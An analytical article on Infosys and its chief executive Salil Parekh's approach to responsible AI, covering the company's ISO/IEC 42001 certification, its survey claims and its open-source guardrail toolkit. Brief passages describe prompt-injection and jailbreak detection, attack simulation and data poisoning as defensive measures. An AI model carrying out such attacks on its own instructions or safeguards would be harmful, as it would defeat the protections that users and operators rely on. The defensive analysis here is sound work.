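# Salil Parekh and Infosys on Responsible AI

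## What Parekh and Infosys say about responsible AI

Infosys is an Indian company based in Bengaluru that builds and runs computer systems for large businesses, including banks, carmakers, telephone companies and retailers. It employs about 300,000 people, and Salil Parekh has been its chief executive since 2018. A growing share of what its clients buy is AI, such as agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision), tools that turn decades-old code into modern software, and chatbots for staff.

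Responsible AI is Infosys's name for building and using AI systems with attention to fairness, privacy, security, safety, transparency and human oversight. What it can cover depends on the company's role in the industry. Infosys has made some small models, including one for writing code, but it mostly builds on other companies' models. At an investor event whose transcript Infosys (2026) filed with the stock exchanges, its head of global services, Balakrishna D.R., named models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, along with open ones such as DeepSeek and Llama. For the car rental company Hertz, his teams had a Claude model write code and an OpenAI model criticise it.

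For a company in that position, responsible AI is mostly about deployment. The company has little say over how developers train frontier models, the most capable ones, but it decides where to use a model, which data the model can read, which outputs to block and when a person must approve a step.

### The programme since 2023

The programme began with a statement of principles. In a short vision document, Infosys (2023) set out seven "pillars":

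1. Transparency and clarity: showing how a system decides and what data it uses, as far as is technically possible.
2. Fairness and eradicating bias: testing and auditing for bias by race, gender, age and socio-economic status, among other things.
3. Equal access and inclusivity: seeking the views of diverse groups during development, and keeping AI affordable.
4. Safeguarding human rights: building in protections, above all for privacy and copyright.
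5. Human + AI, not human vs AI: retraining employees whose jobs AI changes.
6. Ethical innovation: favouring uses that help communities and marginalised groups, while still improving "our bottom line".
7. Global responsible AI adoption: taking part in debates on standards and regulation, and acting as a role model for the industry.

None of these comes with a number, a deadline or a consequence for failure. Testing for bias and retraining staff come closest to being verifiable. In the pages on how it applies the principles, Infosys wrote that when an AI project starts, its internal workflow software automatically tracks and enforces the guidelines. It said a scoring system lets low-risk projects through, and only exceptional cases go to a person to decide.

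Infosys probably set up its Responsible AI Office in late 2023. The Office writes internal rules, tracks risks and incidents, and supports the services sold to clients. Infosys (2023) listed the "Infosys Responsible AI office launch" on the agenda of a summit it held in Bengaluru on 29 November 2023, and that year's vision document names Syed Ahmed as the Office's head. CFOtech UK, reporting on the company's open-source toolkit in February 2025, dated the launch to 2024, probably because of a press release of 27 February 2024 in which Infosys (2024) presented the Office alongside a new line of products.

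The Office had two jobs, according to that release. It was to be the central body for AI governance, maintaining standards and policies and making sure that developers followed them. It was also to "complement" the new products and ensure that they dealt with clients' technical and legal problems. The people who oversee the company's AI projects therefore also support products it sells. A firm that advises others on governance ought to have practised it, so this overlap is not improper in itself, but it makes the Office's public statements harder to interpret.

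The products form the Responsible AI Suite, part of Topaz, Infosys' brand for AI services. The company sorts them into three groups, Scan, Shield and Steer, which it collectively calls AI3S. Its *Responsible AI Framework for Ethical Enterprise Innovation* explains the groups.

Scan assesses a client's AI risks and compliance. Its "Watchtower" service tracks new laws, threats and vulnerabilities. Assessments and audits measure how ready the client is for regulation, and a "Control Center" monitors the client's AI systems and alerts staff when one looks likely to break a rule.

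Shield is the technical part. Its guardrails are software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks, edits or flags it. Other tools detect attacks on models, such as poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). Shield also includes a service that redesigns business processes so that a person steps in or an alarm goes off when the AI fails.

Steer is a consulting service in which Infosys helps a client set up its own responsible-AI team, write policies and plan for an AI crisis. The 2024 release added legal consultation and contract reviews.

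Infosys also says these offerings helped its own move to AI. But it describes AI3S almost entirely as a catalogue of what clients can buy, and says less about which of these tools an Infosys project must pass through before it goes live.

Infosys has also taken three steps that go beyond describing its programme. In May 2024, an auditor certified its AI management system (the policies, roles and reviews by which it governs AI work) against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Infosys released the toolkit in February 2025 and has answered a voluntary questionnaire on AI risk hosted by the OECD.

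### Parekh and his colleagues

Much of the programme's public language comes from people who report to Parekh. Four executives, not including Parekh, supplied statements for the 2023 vision document. The statements from the chief technology officer and the general counsel share nearly identical sentences, including the promise that Infosys's AI must "comply with all relevant laws and regulations". Ahmed, the head of the Office, went further and wrote of having "proactively instituted self-regulation".

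Balakrishna has been the most regular spokesman, and in each of the three statements cited here he presented principles alongside Infosys products. In *Responsible by design cornerstone of AI-first strategy*, an e-mail interview with Baruah (2023), he listed the worries about generative AI as intellectual property, privacy, toxicity, hallucination and security. He said Infosys had built guardrails against them, and in the same answer mentioned its "dedicated offerings for customers". In the February 2024 release he called responsible deployment "a business imperative", and a year later, when the toolkit came out, he said ethical adoption was "no longer optional".

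Parekh's own remarks are shorter and less polished. In April 2026, Rachel Oppenheim interviewed him at the news company Semafor's World Economy summit in Washington. Her last question was how companies could treat responsibility, governance and safety as "more than a box-checking exercise". Infosys published his reply in *Unlocking AI Value* (2026).

Parekh began with bias, saying that models and agents "if not built responsibly can have tremendous bias in them". He said people also build bias into ordinary software, but he thought it was even more difficult, though possible, to remove from AI. Infosys therefore has "a responsible AI method of checking that" before it rolls out anything it builds. He said almost every client agrees with this approach, so there is no big discussion about it. He acknowledged that there is a lot of demand for speed and that "sometimes people may overlook the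 responsible AI framework", but said that people follow it for the most part.

Parekh's answer was thin. He gave no example of a project that the check had delayed or stopped, and he did not explain who runs it or what happens when a system fails. The only hazard he named was bias. But his concession is more valuable than the rest of the answer because it goes against his own interest. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 account of software that enforces the guidelines automatically, since people cannot easily overlook a control built into their workflow. Perhaps the automatic system covers less than the vision document implied, or perhaps Parekh meant clients' teams and not his own. His wording could refer to either group. Oppenheim did not ask about this before the session ended.

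Oppenheim is Semafor's chief commercial officer, not a reporter, and the conversation appears to have been a partner session, which is produced by Semafor's commercial team. The explicit notice comes from a different interview that Parekh gave at the summit. *CEOInterviews.AI*'s transcript of that interview, *Infosys CEO Salil Parekh at Semafor World Economy* (2026), calls it "a partner session produced by Semafor's commercial team" and says that editorial staff had no role. Semafor's online programme does not list the Oppenheim conversation, but the six talks it lists with her as host are all tagged as partner sessions. Infosys (2025) had also announced an earlier joint report with Semafor on AI and the global economy. These commercial ties explain why nobody pressed Parekh on his answer, but they do not make it false.

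In that other interview, he was asked about the decisions leaders face on investment, infrastructure and governance, but he didn't address governance separately. He said success depends on sponsorship from the very top, and described the workstation next to his office where he shows visiting executives how quickly he can build a system with AI.

Two months earlier, on 20 February 2026, Parekh joined other technology executives on a panel at the AI Impact Summit. When asked about misuse, he stressed responsible-AI frameworks and the ethical training and deployment of models, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

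By October, the risks Parekh noted were of a different kind, mainly threats to the growth of AI as a business. Rediff's *Infosys CEO Predicts AI Will Drive Half Of Company's Work* (2026), an account of his appearance at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, lists expensive chips, uncertainty over how long computing capacity will last, and a possible backlash against AI in Western societies. The backlash comes closest to a concern about what AI does to people, but the article presents it, too, as a risk to the industry.

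Parekh's concerns are bias, misuse, haste, cost and public hostility, all of which matter to someone who sells and installs AI. In these remarks he does not discuss alignment (whether a capable system pursues the goals its makers intend) or catastrophic risk. But the remarks come from only a handful of business appearances, so he may have views on either subject that he did not express there.

### Trust as a line of business

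At Infosys's Investor AI Day on 17 February 2026, Parekh presented six areas of growth: AI strategy and engineering, data, business processes, the modernisation of old systems, physical AI (AI inside devices) and "AI trust". He estimated that the whole market would be worth $300 billion to $400 billion a year by 2030. He said AI trust includes cybersecurity and responsible AI, which he called "something where Infosys is leading".

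Dinesh Rao, a chief delivery officer, argued later that morning that trust had to run through the other five areas and would set a company apart. He asked the audience who had used AI, supposing that every hand would go up, and then asked how many trusted the output. Models hallucinate, attackers breach them, and new laws add obligations, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use is. Infosys wanted "to build the trust to our customers", he said, and "we want to monetize the trust for our customers".

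The last phrase is easy to quote unkindly, but the words "for our customers" suggest Rao may have meant that Infosys would help clients earn money from being trusted. Either way, he was describing trust as a source of revenue to an audience that had come to hear about revenue.

The amount of revenue is unclear. Parekh told the investors that the six areas together made up 5.5% of the company's revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Gandharv (2026) reported in *Infosys Q2 Earnings* that AI's share of revenue had reached 8.2% in the June 2026 quarter and 10.5% in the September quarter, when total revenue was $5.145 billion. The September share comes to about $540 million. Parekh said in October that if the pace holds, AI services could be almost half of Infosys's work in two or three years.

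All these figures are for AI as a whole. Parekh did not divide the 5.5% among the six areas in his presentation, and the October report of the results has no separate line for AI trust. An outsider cannot tell from the figures whether responsible AI is a real business for Infosys or mainly helps it sell its work in the other five areas.

### The 2025 survey

Infosys also makes its case with a survey by its research arm, the Infosys Knowledge Institute. For *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), the institute surveyed 1,502 senior executives in March and April 2025. They worked in 14 industries, at businesses with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Australia and New Zealand. The institute also interviewed executives, 15 according to the report's appendix and 40 according to the press release (Infosys, 2025).

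Ninety-five percent of the executives had seen at least one problem with AI at their company in the past two years. The problems included privacy violations (33%), inaccurate or harmful predictions (32%), a lack of explainability (30%) and security breaches (27%). A figure near 100% is unsurprising, because any large company that uses AI to make forecasts has had an inaccurate prediction.

The severity ratings are hard to reconcile with the reported losses. Of the executives who rated the damage, 39% called it severe or extremely severe, which the Institute defined as threatening the company's existence. Yet the average direct financial loss was about $800,000 over two years. For a company with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, that is no more than 0.04% of revenue over the period. The loss figure excludes fines and damage to reputation, and about half of the respondents reported such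 harm, so the two results can both be accurate. The Institute conceded that many of the deployments were small and that their actual impact was often limited.

The researchers then scored each company on Infosys's RAISE BAR scale, which covers trust, risk mitigation, data and AI governance, and sustainability. Only 25 companies, under 2%, met the full standard and ranked as "leaders". Another 15% were "followers", with about three-quarters of the standards in place, and 83% were "beginners".

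| Group | Incident cost per AI project | Average severity score | Responsible AI as share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | $10,700 | 3.9 | 21% |
| Followers | $17,600 | 4.0 | 25% |
| Beginners | $17,600 | 4.7 | 25% |

The Institute concluded from this that leaders can expect 39% lower losses. But followers paid exactly as much per project as beginners, despite having adopted most of the practices. The whole saving appears among 25 companies at most. The fall in severity from one group to the next is better evidence. Even so, these are correlations, as the appendix acknowledges, and a company that is well run in general might both score higher and suffer less. The Institute also reported that companies with more than 25 people on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams, which doesn't help the sales case. It suggested this was because bigger teams oversee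 more projects and notice more incidents.

At the end of the report, the Institute advises companies to learn from the leaders, combine two ways of organising their technology teams, build guardrails into a shared platform and set up a responsible-AI office. It offers Infosys's own Office and the AI3S system as the model for such an office. Ahmed and several of his colleagues are among the report's listed contributors, and Infosys sells services to help companies follow this advice. The survey is decent evidence that executives at large companies worry about AI incidents, but weak evidence that Infosys's remedy works.

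### When a commitment counts

A fair reply to this suspicion is that a commercial motive can pay for real safeguards. As an example, Balakrishna told investors that Danske Bank's staff wanted to use ChatGPT but the bank wanted guardrails, so Infosys built the bank a version that now has more than 16,000 users. A client that pays for a guardrail has good reason to complain when it fails. A team that earns money is also harder to cut in a bad year than one that depends on goodwill. If AI trust grows with the rest of the AI business, engineers working on bias and security should find it easier to get a budget.

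The reply holds only where the client's own interests are at stake. A bank will pay to stop its chatbot leaking account details. It has less reason to pay for a check that protects loan applicants who will never learn why the model rejected them, unless a regulator or a newspaper takes an interest. Clients presumably also create much of the demand for speed that Parekh described, which gives people a reason to skip the safeguards.

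So the fact that Infosys profits from responsible AI settles little either way. A more useful test is to ask of each commitment whether it meets three conditions:

1. Neither the law nor clients require it.
2. It costs the company something, whether money, time or lost business.
3. Outsiders can check that the company keeps it.

The law requires Infosys to obey the EU AI Act, and banks pay it for the guardrails they order. Both may do a great deal of good, but neither shows that Infosys would do more than it has to. A promise that takes no money or effort to keep doesn't show this either, because any competitor could make it, and if outsiders can't check a promise, they can't tell whether it was kept. The check that Parekh says Infosys runs before it rolls out anything it builds may well be voluntary and take some effort, since he did not say that anyone demands it and it presumably takes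 time. But his account alone gives outsiders no way to confirm that Infosys runs it.

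## The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and what it proves

An outside auditor has at least looked at how Infosys governs AI. On 7 May 2024, Infosys (2024) announced that TUV India, part of the German testing group TÜV NORD, had certified its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Infosys described itself as "among the first IT services companies globally" to earn the certificate. It didn't say how many others had one, but the claim is plausible because the standard had been published only about five months earlier.

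In the same release, Infosys called the certified framework part of its Responsible AI Suite, the "10+ offerings" it sells to clients under the AI3S headings. TUV India certified how Infosys manages AI work, though a hurried reader could take the certificate as approval of those products. Two TUV India executives supplied quotes as warm as the company's own, and one looked forward to "continued collaboration". Such quotes are normal in these announcements, but neither executive reported what the auditors had found.

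### How the standard works

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, much as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that all three share one structure, in which clauses 4 to 10 hold the requirements and the organisation works through them in a repeating cycle of plan, do, check and act.

- Plan (clauses 4 to 6): the organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers, and whether it makes AI, supplies it or only uses it. Senior managers set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks and decide how to treat them.
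- Do (clauses 7 and 8): the organisation trains people, keeps documents, and carries out the assessments and controls in its daily work.
- Check (clause 9): it measures results and audits itself, and senior managers review what turns up.
- Act (clause 10): it corrects failures and changes the system so that they don't recur.

The planning stage includes a risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong and how badly. It also includes a separate impact assessment of what a system could do to individuals, groups or society, including people who never chose to use it.

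The organisation draws on Annex A to treat the risks. The annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, covering matters such as data, documentation and suppliers. The organisation records which controls it applies, and why it has left any out, in a "statement of applicability". Two certified companies can therefore be running rather different sets of controls. The standard also does not set a pass mark for an AI system. As Dhiman points out, it leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are high or unacceptable.

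Certifiers usually audit in two stages. They first read the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready, and then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents say. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. To keep it after the three years, the organisation must go through a new audit.

### A CV-screening tool under audit

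Take an invented case. A retail chain hires Infosys to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for jobs in its shops.

An auditor who picked this project would first check that it appears in Infosys's inventory of AI systems and that somebody is responsible for it. The auditor would then check whether the team finished the risk and impact assessments before launch, and whether it considered rejected applicants as well as the client. If the team had listed bias by sex and age as a risk, the auditor would look for a test with a date, a result and a named approver. The auditor might also ask where the test CVs came from, how the team watches the tool after launch, and what happened to the last complaint about it.

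This is worth having. A company that never asks whom its software could hurt should struggle to pass.

But the auditor would not normally run the tool. Suppose the team found a gap of two percentage points between the rates at which the tool shortlisted men and women, and approved the launch because its own limit was five. Nobody looked separately at women over 50, whom the tool shortlists at a rate 15 points lower than everyone else. An alert auditor might ask why the team hadn't combined age with sex, but an ordinary one would see a sensible procedure and a complete set of records, and the tool would continue to reject older women more often than other applicants.

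The auditor might also never open the file. IBM's customer case study *AI at scale* reports more than 2,700 AI use cases in Infosys's governance system, so an auditor can only check a sample of them.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, give a small example of what testing adds. They rebuilt the emotion-recognition model behind an art installation and assessed it with a checklist from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version lacked the demographic data needed to judge its fairness. While improving it, they ran technical tests and found further faults in the documentation, the testing procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. This was one model, assessed by its own builders on two of the checklist's six dimensions, and it was not an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Still, they found the faults by running the model,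 which an auditor of a management system does not have to do.

### Why it doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act

If the retailer used the tool in the European Union, the AI Act would treat it as high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job. The Act's duties for high-risk systems cover the particular tool's data, logs, accuracy and human oversight. The tool must also go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's own requirements. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Dhiman notes that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to defer them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

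Infosys's certificate can't substitute for any of this. Autischer and colleagues state that certification "does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act", since the standard concerns management and is not a technical specification for individual systems. TÜV NORD, TUV India's parent group, also tells prospective customers that a certificate is a strong foundation for compliance but does not automatically meet every legal requirement. TÜV NORD's statement is good evidence because a seller of certificates has no reason to understate what they do.

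The management system's risk assessment, test results and approvals for the CV tool could all go into the file that the Act requires, and Dhiman's paper is largely a scheme for reusing evidence this way. A company with a working management system should therefore find compliance cheaper, though it still has to comply for each AI system.

### What the scope can hide

A certificate applies only to the activities and places listed in its scope. Scopes differ greatly between two public certificates, LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2026) for ANS, a cloud services company in Manchester, and TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) for Mphasis, an Indian IT services company.

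| Company | Certifier | What the certificate covers | Sites | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | LRQA | Its role as a user of Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio; the services listed include hosting, consulting and training | 2 | September 2028 |
| Mphasis | TÜV SÜD | Developing, providing and using AI for client delivery and support functions | 17 | August 2028 |
| Infosys | TUV India | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished |

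Both companies are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. But the CV-screening tool would clearly fall within the scope of Mphasis's certificate, whereas ANS's certificate covers ANS as a user of AI and would probably not extend to building such a tool. A certificate can also cover only part of a business. DQS, another certifier, issued one to a single engineering unit of HCLTech, one of Infosys's larger Indian competitors.

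The Mphasis certificate also carries a warning that it "does not authorize the labelling of products or services". India's accreditation body, the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), has a similar rule. Its *News Updates May 2026* (2026) forbids using the NABCB symbol with a management-system certificate in any way that would suggest approval of a product, process or service.

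Infosys does not appear to have published its certificate, so outsiders can't tell which activities and offices TUV India examined. The company still lists ISO 42001 on its *Performance* page among its certifications for the financial year to March 2026, but doesn't give the certifier, scope or expiry date. In the 2024 release, it said the standard would let it embed good management in client work, internal use and product development. This suggests a broad scope, but it describes how Infosys could use the standard, not what the auditors covered.

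If the certificate has the usual three-year life, it will expire around May 2027, so the absence of a renewal notice so far means nothing. Clients can presumably ask for a copy, and those buying something like the CV tool should do so.

### Who checks the auditor

Certification is an auditor's finding that an organisation meets a standard. A separate body can accredit the auditor, which confirms the auditor's competence, impartiality and consistency, according to UKAS, the British accreditation body.

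This matters more in a new field, because a company can start selling AI audits before anyone has examined its auditors. In November 2025, the British certifier BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. The worry is reasonable, though BSI had something to gain from the comparison because it was announcing its own accreditation.

Infosys obtained its certificate before most of this checking was in place. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the US accreditation body ANAB opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024. Schellman (2024) was the first certifier ANAB accredited, and it announced its accreditation on 24 September, more than four months after Infosys announced its certificate. The Dutch accreditation body RvA had accredited BSI (2024) by 9 December. In November 2025, BSI also became the first certifier accredited by UKAS for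 the standard.

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, was published only in 2025. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) show what it adds. Certifiers must define how much their auditors need to know about AI and the laws that apply to the client. They must sort their work by technical area, since auditing a model for cancer care takes different expertise from auditing a general one. They must also set the length of an audit according to whether the client produces, provides or uses AI. TUV India may have followed similar rules of its own in 2024, but ISO/IEC 42006 had not yet been published.

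APAC, the Asia-Pacific association of accreditation bodies, granted India's NABCB recognition for this field on 12 August 2025, according to APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025). APAC's recognition helps certificates issued under one member's accreditation gain acceptance abroad.

It is unclear whether or when TUV India itself gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. TÜV NORD received its UKAS and RvA accreditations at a ceremony on 30 January 2026. Its announcement mentions neither TUV India nor certificates the group had already issued, and one company's accreditation doesn't necessarily extend to its subsidiaries. In December 2025, TÜV NORD's *TUV India receives NABCB Accreditation for Asset Management System* (2025) announced an Indian accreditation for a different standard, ISO 55001. No similar announcement for ISO/IEC 42001 has been found. In TÜV NORD's *ISO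 42001*, a guide for South Asian companies, a TUV India executive describes the certification audit as a job for "an accredited certification body". The executive calls TUV India "credible" but doesn't mention an accreditation for this standard.

The 2024 certificate could still have been accredited. UKAS and ANAB had not yet accredited anyone for this standard, but NABCB could have accredited certifiers before the region recognised its work. The accreditation could also have come from a body in another country.

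Infosys's certificate may also have become accredited since, if its auditor gained accreditation after issuing it. The American auditor A-LIGN, for example, certified the AI video company Synthesia before gaining its own accreditation, and afterwards said that Synthesia and other existing customers would now have accredited certification.

The next certificate should be easier to interpret, because since 1 July 2026 NABCB has required the certifiers it accredits to put its symbol on the certificates they issue. It advises buyers to look for an accredited issuer, a valid accreditation mark, a certificate number, a scope and dates. Infosys has disclosed only the issuer and an approximate date. A press release needn't include all of this, but Infosys could provide most of it by posting the certificate.

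### The system behind the certificate

IBM gives the fullest outside description of how Infosys's AI management system runs. Infosys built the system with watsonx.governance, an IBM product for tracking AI systems and their risks. The system covers AI that Infosys uses internally, builds for clients or gets from third parties. When a team registers a use case, the software fills in part of a compliance questionnaire and assigns a risk category based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. An AI Review Board gives approvals early in development. Low-risk tools and tools already on an approved list go straight through, as in the workflow Infosys described in 2023. Dashboards and alerts then track how the models behave.

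The CV-screening tool could slip through that shortcut. If the team registered it as software for summarising documents and left out that it ranks job applicants, the automatic sorting might class it as low-risk and the Board might never see it. An auditor would do well to ask whether Infosys checks a sample of the low-risk cases by hand.

IBM has a commercial interest in praising the system, since Infosys is its customer and the two companies now jointly sell the same governance model to clients. IBM credits the system with a 150% gain in "operational efficiency" but doesn't define the measure. It also doesn't say how many projects the Board rejected or sent back, which would reveal more about the system than the 2,700 projects it processed. IBM doesn't specify whether this is the same system that TUV India audited in 2024.

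### An early move that others have followed

There is a decent case in Infosys's favour. The standard was voluntary, and Infosys was certified within about five months of its publication, when few clients can have been asking for it. Preparing a company of Infosys's size for an audit takes staff time and money, even if the scope was narrow. Certification also exposes the company to a recurring check it could have avoided. Infosys' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to the OECD's questionnaire, reports "periodic external audits for ISO 42001", as one would expect if the annual surveillance audits are taking place.

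The certificate meets the first two of the three conditions set out earlier reasonably well, because it was voluntary and cost something. It meets the third only in part. Outsiders know that TUV India found the system good enough to certify in 2024, but they don't know how much of Infosys the auditor examined or what the later audits found.

Early certification has also lost much of its value. In 2024, Balakrishna said that the certification "distinguishes us". Mphasis earned its certificate in August 2025, and in BSI's survey that autumn 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. HCLTech (2026) announced a company-wide certificate in July 2026. It named Schellman as the certifier and ANAB as Schellman's accreditor, and listed the areas covered, including software engineering, IT operations and business process services. That one press release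 gives clients more information about HCLTech's certificate than everything Infosys seems to have published about its own since 2024.

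## The open-source toolkit and how it works

Outsiders can download and run Infosys's Responsible AI Toolkit, though they can't read the audit behind the company's certificate. Developers attach the toolkit's programs to an AI system to screen inputs and outputs, test it for weaknesses and measure its bias. The open-source index Ecosyste.ms dates the public code repository to 11 September 2024. Infosys announced the toolkit on 26 February 2025, according to LatestLY (2025).

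Infosys released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. A month later, on 31 March, Linux Foundation Networking (2025), which coordinates open-source projects for computer networks, announced that Infosys had contributed the toolkit to Salus, a new project. In principle, other companies can help maintain the code there, though Infosys is the only contributor named in the announcement.

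In its documentation, Infosys lists the toolkit under Shield, the technical part of AI3S, alongside two separate offerings, Gen AI Guardrails and Responsible AI Gateway.

### The modules

SourcePulse's *Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit*, a machine-written summary of the repository, lists these main parts:

- Moderation runs checks on users' prompts and on the model's answers.
- Privacy finds personal data and can mask it.
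- Safety detects toxic content and can mask nudity.
- Security simulates attacks on a model and offers defences.
- Hallucination detection scores answers in systems where the model works from retrieved documents.
- Explainability estimates how much each input contributed to a decision or, for a language model, has it set out its reasoning.
- Fairness compares a model's decisions across groups and can adjust them to narrow a gap.

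Infosys assembled much of the toolkit from existing parts. In the readme for its *Responsible-AI-Moderation Model*, it describes the module as a wrapper for other AI models, which users must download separately. These include Detoxify, which scores text for toxicity, and small classifiers for gibberish and computer code. Reusing established models is normal and usually wise, but it means Infosys mainly contributed the packaging, which can still save a company a lot of work.

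### A prompt with a passport number

Suppose an airline uses the toolkit with its customer-service chatbot. A customer writes that the name on a booking is misspelled and gives a passport number so the airline can check. Infosys' *Moderation Layer* documentation describes the checks the message would go through.

1. If the message isn't in English, the system translates it, using Google's or Microsoft's service if the airline has chosen one.
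2. Classifiers score the message for toxicity, for prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions) and for jailbreaks (attempts to get round its safety rules). The system compares each score with a threshold. It also looks for profanity and banned topics. This message should pass.
3. The privacy check looks for the kinds of personal data that the airline has chosen to block. If passport numbers are on the list, the message fails.
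4. The airline decides what a failure leads to. In Infosys' *How LLM guardrails safeguard your enterprise AI journey*, the options include blocking the prompt, asking the customer to rephrase it and redacting the sensitive part. Redaction suits this customer best, since the chatbot can still help with the name.
5. The model receives the redacted message and drafts an answer.
6. The system checks the draft for toxicity, profanity, banned topics and personal data. It skips the injection and jailbreak checks but adds others for readability, relevance and refusals. If the model had pulled another passenger's passport number from the booking system, the privacy check should catch it here.

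The third step may not work as installed. Infosys warns in the readme that the privacy check misses passport numbers until the user edits one line of the code, replacing "None" with an empty list. If the airline overlooked that note, the passport number would reach the model and the privacy check would report a pass. Infosys argues for two rounds of checks because one can catch what the other misses, but both rounds seem to rely on the same privacy check, so both would miss the number. It is odd to leave such a small repair to the user, though the readme is undated and Infosys may have fixed the fault since.

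Another problem is that translation appears to come before the privacy check, so a message in Hindi could carry the passport number to Google or Microsoft before the toolkit checks for it. The toolkit also has "template-based" guardrails, which use a large language model to check a prompt against written rules. If an outside company hosts that model, the check itself sends the number outside the airline. The airline may have contracts that cover this, but a company that installs the toolkit to keep personal data in-house should check its setup carefully.

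The documentation is careless in places. As of February 2026, the entry for "Evaluator Check" discussed elevator inspection requests, and the entry for "Random Noise Check" described listening to elevators for unusual sounds. It reads as though a chatbot mistook "evaluator" for "elevator" and nobody proofread the result. These mistakes are awkward in a manual for software meant to catch hallucinations, but they don't affect the code.

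Teams mostly do security testing before launch, whereas moderation screens live traffic. The tools attack the team's own model with hostile prompts or altered images and data, and record which attacks succeed so the team can fix the weaknesses. SourcePulse lists advanced tests of this kind both as a feature and as "upcoming", so it's unclear how many work yet.

### A fairness score, worked through

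The fairness module includes a measure called statistical parity difference, which is the approval rate of one group minus that of another. Suppose a bank's model approves 30 of 100 loan applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B:

30/100 − 45/100 = 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15

Zero would mean equal rates. The score of −0.15 means that group A's approval rate is 15 percentage points lower. It can't tell the bank why. Suppose the applicants' incomes looked like this:

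| | Group A: approved / applied | Group B: approved / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 14 / 20 (70%) | 35 / 50 (70%) |
| Lower income | 16 / 80 (20%) | 10 / 50 (20%) |
| All | 30 / 100 (30%) | 45 / 100 (45%) |

Here the model approves people in the same income band at the same rate, and the whole gap arises because fewer people in group A have higher incomes. But the score would also be −0.15 if the two groups had identical incomes and the model marked group A down. Even in the first case, the bank would have to decide whether income is a fair criterion, since past discrimination may be why group A earns less.

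With only 100 applicants in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.28 to −0.02, so the true difference could be large or close to zero. The bank could also bring the score to zero by approving 15 more people from group A at random, including some who can't repay.

The toolkit also offers a correction based on "equalized odds", which requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. This is closer to what many people mean by fairness. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it lacks much of the data it needs. The software can calculate either measure, but someone at the bank has to choose between them and defend the choice.

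These methods are older than Infosys's toolkit. The Linux Foundation page for AI Fairness 360, which IBM developed, lists more than 70 fairness metrics, including statistical parity difference. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), IBM advised people to use its toolkit only for decisions about allocating something or assessing risk, and only where the protected attributes, such as sex or race, are well defined. Infosys's product page carries no similar warning.

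### Scoring explanations

The most detailed published test using the toolkit comes from Infosys's own Responsible AI Office. In *BELL*, Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) gave language models mathematical problems and prompted them in several ways to reason step by step. They scored each explanation for coherence, uncertainty and similarity to a reference answer, and averaged the three scores.

The printed formula adds uncertainty to the total, so a less confident model would score higher unless the code reverses the scale. The reference answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so a model gets a higher similarity score when its answers resemble theirs. None of the three scores shows whether the stated reasoning actually produced the answer, which is the hard part of explaining a language model.

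The paper's hallucination score has a related weakness. It equals 1 − 0.8 × (the average of several quality scores) − 0.2 × (the average similarity score). An answer with 0.9 for quality and 0.8 for similarity gets 1 − 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.12, which suggests little hallucination. But a well-written solution to a math problem can also get a low score because it closely resembles the reference, even if its final number is wrong.

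Ahmed and colleagues compared language models, but they did not measure how often the toolkit's guardrails miss an attack or block a harmless message.

### What Infosys claims for it

Infosys says on its product page that the toolkit "supports all AI models". According to SourcePulse's summary, Infosys optimised the toolkit for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for running OpenAI's models, and people who use other language models have to change the configuration themselves. Both statements can be true if "supports" means "can be made to work with", but a start-up could need either an Azure OpenAI subscription or several days of an engineer's time to reconfigure the toolkit.

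Infosys also says the toolkit embeds its checks "without compromising on performance or user-experience". But in its own article on guardrails, Infosys acknowledges that template-based checks add delay, cost and operational work, while the faster classifiers can miss rare or unfamiliar cases. The article is the better guide for companies deciding what to install.

Before the launch, Infosys offered the toolkit to start-ups, clients, universities, government bodies and others for testing. It called these beta tests "a resounding success" and said the toolkit had won wide acclaim. It didn't name the testers, say how many there were or describe what they tried. Neither the product page nor the moderation layer's documentation gives error rates or cites an independent benchmark.

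Error rates matter because even a good guardrail can block many harmless messages. If a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them attacks, a guardrail that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages would stop 95 attacks and 999 ordinary messages. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attacks could do. A company needs both percentages to make that judgement, and the description "a resounding success" doesn't include them.

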